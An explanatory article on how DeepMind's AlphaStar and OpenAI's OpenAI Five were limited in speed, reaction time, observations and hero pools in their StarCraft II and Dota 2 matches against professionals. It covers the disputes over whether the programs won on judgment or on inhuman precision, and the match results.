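# Speed limits, camera rules and restricted hero pools in the AlphaStar and OpenAI Five matches

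## How do people and programs play StarCraft II and Dota 2?

StarCraft II and Dota 2 are competitive video games with full-time professional players, in which everyone acts at the same time rather than in turns. In 2018 and 2019, programs from two artificial-intelligence companies beat some of these professionals, OpenAI's OpenAI Five at Dota 2 and DeepMind's AlphaStar at StarCraft II. The programs' own developers limited how fast they could act and how much of the game they received at one time. In Dota 2, the developers also limited which characters and items either side could use. Players and researchers have disputed ever since whether the programs made better decisions than their opponents or won through speed, precision and information that no person has.

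### The two games

In its main competitive form, StarCraft II, made by Blizzard Entertainment, is a game between two players. Each player picks one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), which have different units and require different strategies, and starts with a base and a few workers. The workers gather minerals and gas, which the player uses for buildings, more workers, research and an army. A player wins by eliminating all of the opponent's buildings (Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues, 2017, *StarCraft II*). A game lasts from a few minutes to an hour, and an early choice of building can decide a battle much later.

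Players call managing the economy "macro" and controlling individual units closely in a fight "micro". Good micro means, for instance, pulling a damaged unit out of range just before it dies while the rest of the army fires together on one weak enemy. The damaged unit survives to shoot again, and the enemy has one fewer unit shooting back. Korzekwa, a researcher at AI Impacts, explained in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (2019) that a player with the smaller army can often come out ahead this way. But each rescue takes a selection and a click, and the base needs orders at the same time. Weber (2011), in *APM is not everything in StarCraft*, warned that players who spend too much effort on micro may fall behind in their economy. Faster players can do more of both, so the game rewards speed as well as planning.

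In Dota 2, which Valve released in 2013, two teams of five play on a square map with their bases in opposite corners. Each player controls a "hero", a character with its own abilities. A team wins by destroying the "ancient", the central building in the other team's base. Streams of weak computer-controlled soldiers march towards each base, and players earn gold by killing them and buy items that make their heroes stronger. A unit called the courier carries those items from the base to the heroes. Before play starts, the teams choose their heroes from a hero pool. The regular game had 117 heroes when OpenAI finished its project, but OpenAI Five only ever played with a small part of that pool. A match lasts about 45 minutes. Much of the planning is about which heroes should get the gold and when all five should stop gathering it and attack together.

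A Dota 2 player mostly commands a single hero, so dexterity matters in a different way than it does in StarCraft. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021) treated reaction time, the delay between an event in the game and the player's first response to it, as the key measure of dexterity in Dota 2. For StarCraft they named actions per minute, because players have to give orders to so many units.

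### Counting a player's speed

Actions per minute (APM) is the game's count of the commands a player issues, including repeated and needless ones, scaled to one minute. A player who issues 20 commands in 5 seconds is acting at 240 APM for those 5 seconds. If the player then does nothing for the other 55 seconds, the APM for the whole minute is 20. A burst is a few seconds of play far above the player's own average, and the average over a match doesn't show how many bursts occurred.

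Actions per minute (APM) also depends on the counting method. Liquipedia's *Actions per Minute*, an entry in a wiki about the original StarCraft, lists selections, movement orders and hotkeys among the actions usually counted, but notes that no standard algorithm exists. Sc2gears, a program that analyses recorded games, leaves out the first 90 seconds by default, according to the *apm types* section of its manual. A player who quits after four and a half minutes therefore gets an APM calculated over three minutes. According to a footnote in DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the October 2019 announcement, one AlphaStar command can combine a selection, an ability and a target, and StarCraft II's own counter may register it as up to three actions. The counter does not include camera movements.

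Those cautions also apply to the figures from Vinyals and colleagues, who put the usual human range in 2017 at 30 to 300 actions per minute (APM). They noted that APM rises roughly with skill and that professionals often briefly exceed 500.

Many of the actions counted in a professional's actions per minute (APM) do not help them play. Korzekwa examined the fastest moments in replays, which are files that record every command in a match. In his second game against AlphaStar, Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz reached his highest rate early on by switching back and forth between his workers and his main building without giving either an order. Korzekwa guessed that he might have been warming up his fingers or keeping an eye on both. Korzekwa also tried the habit himself in two games against StarCraft II's built-in computer opponent. He averaged 130 APM with extra clicking and 50 without it, and the games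 went about equally well. The test covered only two games by one self-described weak player, who let the extra clicking lapse during fights, but it does show how easily a player can raise their APM without playing better.

Some rapid input is useful but easy to produce. Korzekwa describes a ten-second stretch in which Serral, then a top player, reached 600 actions per minute (APM), or about 100 actions in total. Roughly a third of them came from holding down a key that turned one batch of creatures after another into soldiers. Keyboard settings can push such repeats past 100 a second, which would register as over 6,000 APM.

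Effective actions per minute (EPM) is the same count without the commands judged redundant. TechTerms, an online glossary, gives the example of a player who right-clicks one spot several times when a single click would do. EPM is better for comparing a person with a program, but someone has to decide which commands are redundant, and the commands from Serral's held key might not be filtered out, because they did real work. EPM also doesn't measure difficulty. Clicking one wounded unit in a moving crowd counts for no more than pressing a key twice. Equal EPM therefore does not mean equal dexterity, since a person can miss that click in a way that a program selecting its target by identification number cannot.

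### Fog of war, the camera and the programming interface

Fog of war is one of two separate limits on what a StarCraft II player knows about the map. It hides enemy units that none of the player's own units can see, so players send scouts to find them. Dota 2 also has fog of war, but there the whole team shares what any member sees. The rule applied to AlphaStar and OpenAI Five just as it did to their opponents. The only exception among StarCraft II programs is Blizzard's built-in opponent, whose three strongest levels cheat with extra resources or a privileged view of the map.

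The camera is the movable view that shows a player one part of the map at a time, beside a small, coarse overview of the whole. People need it because they play through a screen. A program can receive details of every unit outside the fog at once, unless its developers impose a camera. Suppose two armies are fighting in the middle of the map while a few enemy soldiers walk past a lookout at the far edge, so the fog does not hide them. A person has to notice them as dots on the overview, then look away from the battle to see what they are. A program without a camera receives their type, position and health in the same list as everything else. DeepMind's January 2019 announcement, *AlphaStar* (2019), calls what people must manage here an "economy of attention". The AlphaStar versions that played in December 2018 had no camera, but later versions did.

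An agent (a program that observes a game and acts in it) uses a programming interface instead of a screen, mouse and keyboard. It receives game data as lists of values and sends commands back. DeepMind and Blizzard released an interface for StarCraft II in August 2017. To move a selected unit, a person presses a key, perhaps holds down another to queue the order, and clicks on a point. In DeepMind's toolkit, the same move is one instruction that includes the coordinates. AlphaStar used a more direct form of the interface, a list of up to 512 units and other objects with their attributes. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues acknowledged in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that the list includes facts a person has to infer or remember, such as how long until a visible enemy can fire again. Valve supplies an interface for bots in Dota 2, and OpenAI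 (2018) put the game state it delivered at about 20,000 numbers. The Dota 2 interface returns nothing for queries about areas under fog.

Hobbyists and academics have run StarCraft tournaments for bots since an interface to the original game appeared in 2009, and most of those bots control every unit separately. The most successful issued tens of thousands of actions a minute or viewed the entire map at once. Yet according to Vinyals and colleagues, no StarCraft bot before AlphaStar had beaten a professional or even a high-level casual player. Speed without judgment was not enough, but speed may still be valuable to a program whose judgment is already good, and the dispute over AlphaStar is about such a program. Korzekwa thought that speed and good strategy can each partly make up for a lack of the other, but that nobody knew how far.

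### How the two agents learned

Both agents are neural networks that learned by reinforcement learning. The network plays a very large number of games, and after each batch, training adjusts its parameters to make choices that brought more reward more likely. OpenAI Five learned from self-play alone, without human replays. It started from random parameters, with heroes that wandered about the map, and played 80% of its games against its current self and 20% against older versions to avoid settling into a single narrow style. It received rewards for winning and for things that players generally consider good, such as earning gold and destroying buildings. The run that produced the final version lasted from 30 June 2018 to 22 April 2019, and at the end five copies of one network controlled the five heroes. OpenAI wrote fixed scripts for some tasks, including buying items and steering the courier.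 The only data from human games that Berner and colleagues mention is statistics on which items players usually buy, which helped to vary purchases during training.

The version of AlphaStar that DeepMind published in October 2019 first learned to predict human players' actions from 971,000 replays, all by players with a match-making rating (MMR, Blizzard's skill rating, similar to chess Elo) in the top 22%. Imitation alone made it better than 84% of ranked players. It then trained in a league against versions of itself. In ordinary self-play, an agent can learn to beat its latest opponent but forget how to beat an earlier one, and so cycle through strategies as in rock-paper-scissors. DeepMind therefore kept frozen copies of old versions as opponents and added "exploiters", agents trained to find the main agents' weaknesses. The league ran for 44 days and produced almost 900 distinct players.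 Throughout, the training penalised the agent for straying from the human-like behaviour it had started with. The agents of December 2018 came from an earlier 14-day league that also started from replays, and DeepMind attributed their moderate average APM partly to this imitation. OpenAI Five had no comparable source of human habits, so anything that kept its pace near a person's had to come from the way OpenAI connected it to the game.

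### Writing down what counts as fair

A person's body limits their speed and attention, but a program has only the limits its developers build in. Reinforcement learning will favour any advantage those limits allow that helps the program win. A contest between a person and a program therefore needs a fair-play specification, a written set of limits meant to make the contest test the intended skill. The specification may include an action cap, which restricts how many actions the agent can issue within a stated window of time, a delay before the agent responds, or a camera that the agent has to move.

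Vinyals and colleagues justified limiting their agent by noting that StarCraft's designers made the game with human limits in mind, and that removing those limits changes its nature. They conceded that there is no universally accepted notion of fairness for such matches, and worked out their conditions with professional players and Blizzard employees. Which limits make sense depends largely on the skill being tested. OpenAI wanted to study planning and high-level decisions and saw no need to make its agent read a screen; generating images for every training game would also have multiplied the computing needed. Korzekwa took a similar view, arguing that everyone already knows computers are fast, so the interesting program is one that makes better decisions. On that view, limits can be too loose, letting an agent win through superior clicking, or too strict, holding it below what good players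 do every day.

Some restrictions in these matches had purposes other than fairness. OpenAI limited both teams to a short list of heroes, mainly because its agent could not yet handle the rest of the game.

The table lists the matches that the two companies held before an audience or publicised within weeks. DeepMind played its December 2018 series in private and released the recordings on 24 January 2019. OpenAI also tested its agent in private against four professional teams (Team Secret, Team Lithium, SG Esports and Alliance) between August 2018 and February 2019.

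| Date | Game | Event | Opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 June 2018 | Dota 2 | OpenAI internal event | Teams of OpenAI employees and audience members |
| 5 August 2018 | Dota 2 | OpenAI Five Benchmark | Team of match commentators |
| 22–23 August 2018 | Dota 2 | The International, the annual championship | Pain Gaming; a team of Chinese Legends |
| 12 December 2018 | StarCraft II | DeepMind test series | Dario "TLO" Wünsch |
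| 19 December 2018 | StarCraft II | DeepMind test series | Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz |
| 24 January 2019 | StarCraft II | Live exhibition game | Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz |
| 13 April 2019 | Dota 2 | OpenAI Five Finals | OG, the reigning world champions |
| 18–21 April 2019 | Dota 2 | OpenAI Five Arena, online | Any team from the public |
| From July 2019 (results published 30 October) | StarCraft II | Ranked games on Battle.net, Blizzard's online service | European players who had opted in |

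## What could OpenAI Five see, and how quickly could it react?

Dota 2 runs at 30 frames a second. On every fourth frame, the game sent each of OpenAI Five's five networks a new list of values describing the match, and the network could respond with one command. Berner and colleagues call this four-frame cycle a timestep. It lasts 133 milliseconds, so each network could issue up to 7.5 commands a second.

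### The list of values

In the final version of the agent, the list held about 16,000 values, most of which described units. It had room for 189 units: for each team, five heroes, 30 soldiers, 21 buildings, 30 wards (small devices that players plant to watch an area) and a courier, plus 15 neutral creatures. Each unit's entry included its position, the direction it faced, its speed, its attack damage and its health over the last 16 timesteps, or about two seconds. Entries for heroes also covered their items, the state of their spells and the time left on temporary effects such as a stun.

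Each network received some values that people have to judge by eye, including the distance and direction from its own hero to every unit on the list and the time until a projectile in flight would hit. PC Gamer's *Elon Musk heralds the future of AI* pointed out in 2017 that an earlier OpenAI bot, which played a one-against-one version of the game, could read distances from Valve's programming interface, while a person has to learn to judge them during play. OpenAI also wrote scripts to estimate a few things that no player sees directly, such as how long ago a unit last attacked.

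Most enemy units disappeared from OpenAI Five's list when they entered the fog of war. For enemy heroes, the list kept the last visible values and the time since the team had last seen the hero, both of which a human player has to remember.

Critics objected more to the agent receiving all its information at once than to the amount of information. In June 2018, The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2* called this "a pretty big advantage" over people, who have to look around the map. Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, replied that map awareness is a basic skill for people too. He said that players can scroll around, check a small overview map and use keys to select units, and that the agent received only what a human player is allowed to see.

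Human players had to shift their attention to get some of the information that OpenAI Five received automatically. To find out what an enemy hero was carrying, a player had to click on that hero and read a panel, and meanwhile could not watch their own hero. The network received every visible hero's inventory with each observation, whether or not there was any reason to check it. Berner and colleagues acknowledged this difference and wrote that they did not believe it significantly biased comparisons with people, but they reported no experiment to test this.

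The list also left out some things that people can see. Until shortly before June 2018, it did not include the areas covered by Shrapnel, a spell that rains projectiles on a patch of ground. OpenAI observed that the agent learned to walk out of these areas, since it could detect its health falling, but did not learn to avoid entering them.

The list of observations may at one stage have included information the agent should not have had. Berner and colleagues' table of changes to the agent has an entry for 18 August 2018 about removing "cheating" observations (their quotation marks), but they did not explain which values they meant. The agent that won the Benchmark match on 5 August, 13 days earlier, presumably still received them.

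### The form of a command

A command consisted of a primary action, such as moving, attacking or casting a particular spell, and up to three settings: a target unit, an offset on the map and a delay of zero to three frames. To cast Shrapnel, the network picked the spell, a unit from its list and a point on a nine-by-nine grid around that unit. A person casting the same spell moves the camera if the target area is off screen, presses a key, moves the mouse and clicks.

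OpenAI's scripts removed most options that could not work at a given moment, for instance because a spell was still recharging or no valid target was near. In the two games against OG, a hero had about eight primary actions available at an average timestep. With all their possible targets and offsets, these amounted to between 8,000 and 80,000 commands, depending on the hero.

OpenAI Five could target a unit exactly because the network chose it from a list instead of clicking on a moving figure. Its aim at the ground was coarser. Berner and colleagues report that the agent had trouble with the geometry of Fissure, a spell that raises a long ridge of rock, and that it placed a low value on the hero who casts it. They included a delay setting so that the agent could time a command to a single frame, but the agent never learned to use it, and acting at the start of each timestep worked better.

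The June 2018 version of OpenAI Five averaged 150 to 170 actions per minute (APM). It could issue only one command per timestep, which capped it at 450 APM, although OpenAI presented this limit as a consequence of observing every fourth frame. People can keep up the average pace, and the objections to OpenAI Five were mostly about timing and precision.

### How long a response took

OpenAI reported that the June 2018 version had an average reaction time of 80 milliseconds and acknowledged that this was faster than people. It did not publish the calculation, but the frame rate accounts for the figure. One frame lasts about 33 milliseconds. The agent received observations only on every fourth frame, so an event could wait from zero to three frames before the agent observed it, or 1.5 frames on average. If the command took effect one frame later, the total was 2.5 frames, or about 83 milliseconds.

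In July, before the Benchmark match, OpenAI raised the reaction time from 80 to 200 milliseconds, which it described as much closer to human level. It said it had seen no evidence of changes in gameplay, because the agent's strength came more from teamwork and coordination than from reflexes. But OpenAI gave no win rates for the two settings, and the same announcement introduced wards, a larger hero pool and fights with Roshan, a powerful neutral monster. With these other changes, a comparison of the June and July versions could hardly have isolated the effect of the longer reaction time.

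In the final system described by Berner and colleagues, the network receives frames in groups of four. The game runs for another four frames while the network computes, and the command takes effect when the next group is ready. The response therefore comes five to eight frames after an event, depending on where in its group the event falls. This delay is 167 to 267 milliseconds, with an average of 217.

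| Version | Average reaction time | Equivalent in frames |
|---|---|---|
| One-against-one bot, 2017 | 67 ms | 2 |
| OpenAI Five, June 2018 | 80 ms | about 2.5 |
| OpenAI Five, from July 2018 | 200 ms | 6 |
| OpenAI Five, final system | 217 ms | 6.5 |

The final average is four frames, or one timestep, longer than the June figure. OpenAI did not explain in July how it had lengthened the reaction time, but adding one timestep to the June design would have produced almost exactly the figure it announced.

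Berner and colleagues skipped frames partly for fairness, to bring the agent's reactions closer to the human scale, and partly to run training games faster. They also let the game continue while the network computed. This saved computing power, because neither process had to wait for the other, but it lengthened the agent's reaction time.

OpenAI gave 250 milliseconds as a typical human visual reaction time, citing a study of first-year medical students and noting that reliable data on Dota 2 professionals is hard to find. It thought people would probably take longer in a real match, whereas OpenAI Five's reaction time did not change with the situation. In a laboratory test, people usually wait for a signal they expect and have a response ready. In a team fight, the signal may come from any of five enemies, and the right response depends on which enemy it is and what that enemy is doing.

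### The complaints after the Benchmark match

The argument continued despite the longer delay. After the agent beat the team of commentators in August 2018, Matthew Gault wrote a Motherboard article with a headline that described its play as "basically cheating". In a passage reproduced in Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Beating Humans At 'Dota 2' Because It's Basically Cheating*, he attributed the wins to "significant guardrails and an inhuman advantage". The guardrails were the restrictions on the game, and the advantage came from the interface.

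*Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019), a review of fairness in games between people and programs, describes more of Gault's argument. Tournaments have disqualified players for using mice programmed with sequences of commands, and in his view OpenAI Five played "like an entire team with programmable mice and telepathy". He proposed that the agent learn from the picture on the screen instead.

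The comparison between OpenAI Five's interface and a programmed mouse is partly right. A programmed mouse turns one press into several steps that would otherwise take skill, and an OpenAI Five command likewise combined the key, the target and the exact point. This made commands easy to carry out, but the network still had to choose a good one at every timestep, whereas the owner of a programmed mouse fixes the sequence in advance.

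AI researcher Mike Cook wrote a more sympathetic criticism in the same month, in a blog post titled *OpenAI Dota 2: Game Is Hard*. According to Canaan and colleagues, Cook had a positive view of the project overall, but he pointed to moments when the agents interrupted an enemy's spell, or combined powerful spells from several heroes, in ways that seemed impossible for people. The agents' reaction time was already 200 milliseconds by then. Cook also warned that excelling at a few parts of the game, such as team fights, could make the agents look better at the rest than they were.

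PC Gamer's *How the OpenAI Five tore apart a team of Dota 2 pros* quoted a comment from the event that it was not possible to beat the agent "mechanically", and that the way to win was to use fog, items and skills in unexpected ways.

### What a reaction delay leaves untouched

Cook's example of the interrupted spell shows why a human-like delay may not produce human-like play. Many Dota 2 spells take a moment to cast, and an opponent can cancel them by stunning the caster during that time. The list of values OpenAI Five received included whether each visible hero was using an ability and the hero's current animation. If a spell took half a second to cast, the agent could therefore issue its stun between 167 and 267 milliseconds after the cast began, leaving at least 233 milliseconds before the spell finished, with no risk of hitting the wrong unit.

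A person facing the same spell has to be looking at the right hero, recognise the spell from its animation, press the right key and put the cursor on the caster. Even someone who starts to respond after 250 milliseconds has only another 250 to finish responding. The delay OpenAI added slowed the agent's response to a change in the list, but the agent still didn't have to search for the change or aim.

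A delay also matters little when a player can calculate what is coming. The network had to learn the range of each spell from experience, but it could then compare that range with an exact distance. A hero that always stops just outside the range of an enemy's spells does not need to react to them. If a network receives the time remaining on an enemy's stun, it can allow for its own delay and time the next stun to land as the first runs out. People also learn to time such sequences, but they estimate how long the stun has lasted. Canaan and colleagues note that a program would judge spell ranges more accurately than a person even if it had to read them off the screen.

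Gault's word "telepathy" raises the separate issue of how the five heroes acted together. OpenAI wrote in June 2018 that the networks had no explicit communication channel. OpenAI encouraged teamwork with a setting called "team spirit", which determined how much each hero learned from the team's average reward instead of its own. Blitz, a professional commentator who played against the agent, compared it to "five selfless players that know a good general strategy".

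The five networks could coordinate without communicating. They were copies of one network with the same parameters, and their input lists were nearly identical. They also ran on the same four-frame cycle, so all five could receive and respond to an event at the same time. Gershgorn (2018), in *OpenAI built gaming bots that can work as a team*, described this kind of teamwork as having "inhuman precision". In a human team, one player may see an opening before the others, call it out and wait for them to act.

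The final version also linked the five networks more directly. Each network turned its list into an internal summary of the match, and for a quarter of the numbers in that summary, every network used the highest value that any of the five had computed. Berner and colleagues added this step so that a network could respond to the few values that only a teammate received, which included the teammate's own previous action. In principle, a hero could therefore learn what another had just done without observing it in the game. Berner and colleagues did not test how much these differing values mattered and thought that the agent might not need them. No human team has such a link or consists of five copies of the same player, though "telepathy" is an exaggeration.

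### Reasons to think the reflexes mattered less

OpenAI wanted to study planning rather than vision. That is a good reason to give an agent a list of values, but it doesn't settle how much the list contributed to the wins.

The agent's weakness at last-hitting is better support for OpenAI. Last-hitting means landing the final blow on an enemy soldier, which depends on timing and on knowing how much health the soldier has left. In June 2018 the agent had an 80-millisecond reaction time and exact health values, yet Blitz, who watched its test matches, put its last-hitting at about the median for all players. It was already beating teams far above the median. Fast, exact input had evidently not been enough to make it good at a task that seems suited to such input, and it was winning for other reasons.

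OpenAI also argued that the differences from human players mattered most in the one-against-one game, and that even there people could adapt. Dozens of professionals trained against the 2017 bot, and Blitz said it had changed how people approached such games because they had adopted its fast-paced style. They did so without the bot's 67-millisecond reaction time, so at least part of what made the bot effective was within human ability. OpenAI did not measure how large that part was.

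When that first bot appeared, the machine-learning researcher Alex Irpan wrote in *Emergency Post Because OpenAI Just Revealed Their Dota 2 1v1 Bot* (2017) that how impressive the achievement was would depend on details such as how the bot received the state of the game and how often it acted. After the final version beat OG in April 2019, Irpan found its reactions more believable. He wrote that it resembled a player with very good mechanics and that its best moments looked extremely difficult for a person but not impossible. He guessed that the agent still took in information at full speed and that OpenAI had put a fixed delay between its decision and the action.

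The guess was close to the design Berner and colleagues later described, in which the agent still received a list every 133 milliseconds and only its response was delayed. But the delay probably isn't why the agent looked fairer in 2019, because it had been about 200 milliseconds since July 2018. The agent had trained for another eight months, and OpenAI had removed the observations it called "cheating". The games against OG may also have contained fewer of the kind of moments that had troubled Cook.

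### Telling a fast reaction from a good prediction

Cook and Irpan both judged by watching, and a fast reaction can look the same as a correct prediction. If a hero stuns an enemy just as the enemy starts to cast, the player may have seen the cast begin or may have predicted it from the situation. Predicting it is part of what people mean by skill at the game.

Replays could distinguish some of these cases, and OpenAI released full recordings of the games against OG. The final system could not respond to anything in fewer than five frames, so a stun command issued three frames after a spell began must have been a prediction or a coincidence. If most interrupts came five to eight frames after the first visible sign of a spell, and hardly any came earlier, reaction would be the better explanation. The same count for professional players would show how often and how soon they interrupt comparable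 spells.

Wasted stuns would also help show whether an agent is predicting casts or reacting to them. A player who relies on prediction will sometimes stun an enemy who was not about to cast a spell. An agent that makes many well-timed interrupts and almost never wastes a stun this way is probably waiting for the cast to begin.

An ablation, which removes or changes one part of a system to measure what that part contributes, would test OpenAI's claim about reflexes more directly. Berner and colleagues published ablations for such things as batch size, the reward and the size of the hero pool, but none for reaction time. They already rated each new version of the agent by its games against the closest in skill from a pool of 83 reference agents, which ranged from one that played at random to the version that beat OG. They could have trained versions with delays of, say, 80, 200 and 400 milliseconds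 and compared the ratings. Each version would need its own training, because an agent used to one delay would mistime its commands under another. If the ratings barely changed while the number of interrupts fell, OpenAI would have been right that the agent's strength came from something other than its reflexes.

Joint spells need a separate test, because a longer delay would slow all five heroes equally and leave them synchronised. The developers could instead remove the shared part of the networks' internal summaries, or stagger the networks so that they received their lists on different frames. If the heroes still combined their spells just as precisely, the networks would have to be predicting one another's moves.

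## What did OpenAI leave out of Dota 2, and how did results change as it came back?

The version of Dota 2 that OpenAI Five played in June 2018 lacked large parts of the game. Both teams used the same five heroes: Necrophos, Sniper, Viper, Crystal Maiden and Lich. Neither team could place wards, fight Roshan or use items that make a hero invisible. OpenAI restored most of the missing parts over the next ten months but never held a public match with a pool of more than 18 heroes.

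| Stage | Hero pool | Line-ups | Wards, Roshan, invisibility | Items out of play | Couriers per team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | 5 | Same five heroes on both sides | Out | Summons and illusions; Divine Rapier, Bottle, Quelling Blade, Boots of Travel, Tome of Knowledge, Infused Raindrop | Five, invulnerable |
| 5 August 2018 | 18 | Draft; in game three the audience chose the agent's heroes | In | Summons and illusions; Divine Rapier, Bottle | Five, invulnerable |
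| The International, August 2018 | 18 | Chosen before the match by a third party | In | Same as on 5 August | One, killable |
| OG match and public games, April 2019 | 17 | Draft | In | Illusion Rune, Helm of the Dominator, Manta Style, Necronomicon | One, killable |
| Final paper, December 2019 | 17 of 117 | Draft | In | Same four as in April | One, killable |

Accounts differ on which items were barred from the August 2018 match. In July, OpenAI republished its June list with the lifted restrictions struck through, which appears to leave only Divine Rapier and Bottle barred. AFK Gaming (2018) listed all six items from the June list as still barred. The shorter list fits Berner and colleagues, who record that the agent gained Bottle on 12 October and Divine Rapier on 28 November but have no such entry for the other four. Given those dates, The Register's *OpenAI bots smashed in their first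 clash against human Dota 2 pros* was probably wrong to include Bottle among the items allowed at The International. The June and August rules also barred Scan, a team ability that checks an area for enemy heroes, but Berner and colleagues do not mention it among the final limits.

### Limits that saved work and limits that protected people

In June 2018, OpenAI said that most of the restrictions came from "remaining aspects of the game we haven't integrated yet". Each missing part needed its own engineering. When OpenAI first taught the agent to place wards, the network used one output to choose both where to move and where to put a ward, and heroes often dropped wards in the direction they were walking. OpenAI (2018) then split the output in two.

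Early in training the heroes were too weak to kill Roshan, so they learned to avoid it, and they kept avoiding it after they had become strong enough. Berner and colleagues gave Roshan a random amount of health in each training game, from zero to the full value. The heroes then won some of these fights early on and could learn the value of killing it.

OpenAI never brought back items that summon creatures or create illusions, which are copies of a hero. A player who uses them controls several units at once, and Berner and colleagues wanted to avoid the technical complexity of adding that to the agent. OpenAI gave only this engineering reason, but the ban may also have helped the human players, because controlling many units rewards speed and precision more than controlling one hero does.

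Most of the restrictions in the table kept people from using things the agent could not handle. The longer reaction time OpenAI introduced in July 2018 instead held the agent back to make the match fairer. Identical line-ups also made the match fairer, because neither side could start with better heroes, but they meant OpenAI did not have to teach the agent to draft.

Players objected to these limits because they removed decisions as well as objects. In June 2018, Paez wrote in *Elon Musk's OpenAI Dota Dreamteam Sounds Pretty Weak, Actually* that the agent had been "training on easy mode". Without wards, a team cannot plan around what the enemy is doing in places where the team has no heroes. Killing Roshan earns an item that revives a dead hero, which can briefly give a team the equivalent of a sixth player. With identical line-ups, neither team can choose heroes that complement each other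 or counter the opponents.

The June results came from this reduced game. OpenAI Five beat OpenAI's best employees, a group of strong audience members who had never played as a team, and a team from Valve. The Register wrote that it was also beating semi-professionals "with ease", but OpenAI reported a more modest record. The agent won two of its first three games against a semi-professional team at the 99th percentile of players, and two of its first three against an amateur team at the 93rd.

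### What five couriers did to the game

In the regular game at that time, each team shared one courier to deliver items, and opponents could kill it. A badly wounded hero usually had to retreat to heal, because the courier might be dead or carrying something to a teammate. Under OpenAI's rules, every hero had its own invulnerable courier, so a wounded hero could receive one healing item after another and stay at the front.

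The extra couriers favoured early, continuous attacks. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) acknowledged that they had led the agent to its "signature high-pressure playstyle", and that many observers thought the result did not look like real Dota. Because the couriers were invulnerable, players could have used them to explore enemy territory or absorb attacks, so OpenAI forbade both.

Human teams also had five couriers but had not practised with them, while OpenAI Five was playing about 180 years of games against itself every day under this rule. Professionals had spent years learning when a wounded opponent has to retreat, and that knowledge was unreliable when the opponent could stay. The rule could therefore favour OpenAI Five even though it applied equally to both sides.

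A private series against Team Secret on 9 August, played with drafted line-ups and multiple couriers, suggests that strong players could adjust quickly. OpenAI Five won the first game in 17 minutes, then lost the next two in 49 and 39 minutes. Greg Brockman, in a tweet that The Register reproduced, ranked Secret fourth on the professional circuit and wrote that the agent won the first game "as Secret adjusted to Five's playstyle". Three games are too few to establish how much of the early advantage came from unfamiliar rules, but the results are what one would expect if much of it did.

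### Winning and losing in the draft

The commentators who faced OpenAI Five on 5 August had not had that time to adjust. Their team (Blitz, Cap, Fogged, Merlini and MoonMeander) ranked at the 99.95th percentile, and four of the five had played professionally. They surrendered the first game after 22 minutes and the second after 25.

In both games the teams took turns choosing heroes, which is called drafting. OpenAI had trained its network to estimate the probability of winning from the state of a match, and used it to evaluate the opening frame of all 11 million possible match-ups from the 18 heroes. A search program then used these estimates to pick the hero that gave the agent the best chance of winning if its opponents also chose well. The agent's estimated chance of winning was 95% after the first draft, although human observers thought the line-ups were about even, and 76.2% after the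 second.

For the third game, OpenAI asked the audience to choose the agent's heroes, and the audience deliberately chose a bad combination. The agent's estimated chance of winning was 2.9% at the start and rose to 17% at one point, but the agent lost after 36 minutes.

The loss shows how much a result could depend on the line-up. If bad heroes explain the third result, good heroes must also explain part of the first. However, the estimates came from self-play, so they measured how the agent would do against a copy of itself. A human team might have used the same heroes better or worse.

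The draft program also depended on the small pool. The later pool of 17 heroes allowed 4,900,896 match-ups, few enough to evaluate every one, while all 117 heroes would allow roughly 22 quadrillion. Irpan pointed out that a full pool would make this exhaustive evaluation impractical and require a learned drafting method, which he was confident someone could build.

### The losses at The International

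OpenAI replaced the five couriers with one killable courier less than a week before The International, and the agent trained under the new rule for six days. On 22 August it lost in 52 minutes to paiN Gaming, which OpenAI described as one of the world's top 18 teams. The next day it lost in 46 minutes to a team of Chinese stars. OpenAI reported that the agent had a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of both games.

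The agent's style had changed. After the first match, gwern, an essayist who followed the project, wrote that the agent seemed less aggressive with one courier. He also noted that it went for Roshan twice and lost part of its base because of one of those attempts. The Register reported that heroes lingered outside Roshan's lair without attacking and cast powerful spells when few or no enemies were near. OpenAI Five killed more heroes than paiN did but still lost. PC Gamer's *Open AI bots fall to human Dota 2 players at The International* explained that gold matters more than kills, and that killing weak supporting heroes earns less gold than killing the opponents' most important ones.

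Engadget's *AI isn't good enough to beat the best 'Dota 2' players* (2018) cautioned against comparing the two August events because the rules kept changing. Besides the courier change, the opponents were much stronger and a third party had chosen the line-ups. Valve had also released a new version of Dota 2, which OpenAI adopted on 17 August. In the final days, OpenAI's engineers were adjusting the training settings by hand, hoping for a sudden improvement, a practice Berner and colleagues later listed among the project's "bloopers".

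OpenAI did not believe the courier change caused the losses. Team Secret's two wins support that view, since they came under the old rule. A private series in October is weaker evidence. The agent beat Team Lithium three times with one courier, twice using the line-ups from The International, but by then it had trained with one courier for seven weeks. Those wins therefore reveal little about how much the rule hurt it after six days of training.

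### From October 2018 to the match with OG

Berner and colleagues list the results against people as follows.

| Date | Opponent | Games won and lost by OpenAI Five | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 June 2018 | OpenAI employees; audience members | 4–0 | Same heroes on both sides |
| 5 August 2018 | Commentators | 2–1 | Two drafts, then the audience's choice |
| 9 August 2018 | Team Secret | 1–2 | Draft |
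| 22 August 2018 | paiN Gaming | 0–1 | Line-ups chosen beforehand, one courier |
| 23 August 2018 | Chinese Legends | 0–1 | Line-ups chosen beforehand, one courier |
| 5 October 2018 | Team Lithium | 3–0 | Two games with line-ups from The International, one draft |
| 16 January 2019 | SG Esports | 4–0 | One line-up from The International, one draft, two games with the same heroes on both sides |
| 1 February 2019 | Alliance | 3–0 | Draft |
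| 13 April 2019 | OG | 2–0 | Draft |

After The International, OpenAI Five won all 12 of its listed games against professional teams. OpenAI (2019) attributed its improvement mainly to eight times as much training computation. The agent had played about 10,000 years of Dota 2 by The International and about 45,000 by the match with OG. The April version won 99.9% of its games against the August version, but OpenAI acknowledged that this comparison favoured the newer agent, because both played on a game version that only the newer one had trained on. Besides increasing computation, OpenAI had doubled the size of the network's memory and added new items and observations.

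Irpan wrote that one ranking placed OG, the reigning champions, only eleventh in the world by April, but he did not think this mattered because the agent had other wins over professionals. In *OpenAI next TI champions?*, Ramadani noted that the series did not use Captains Mode, the traditional format in which professional captains draft from more than 100 heroes.

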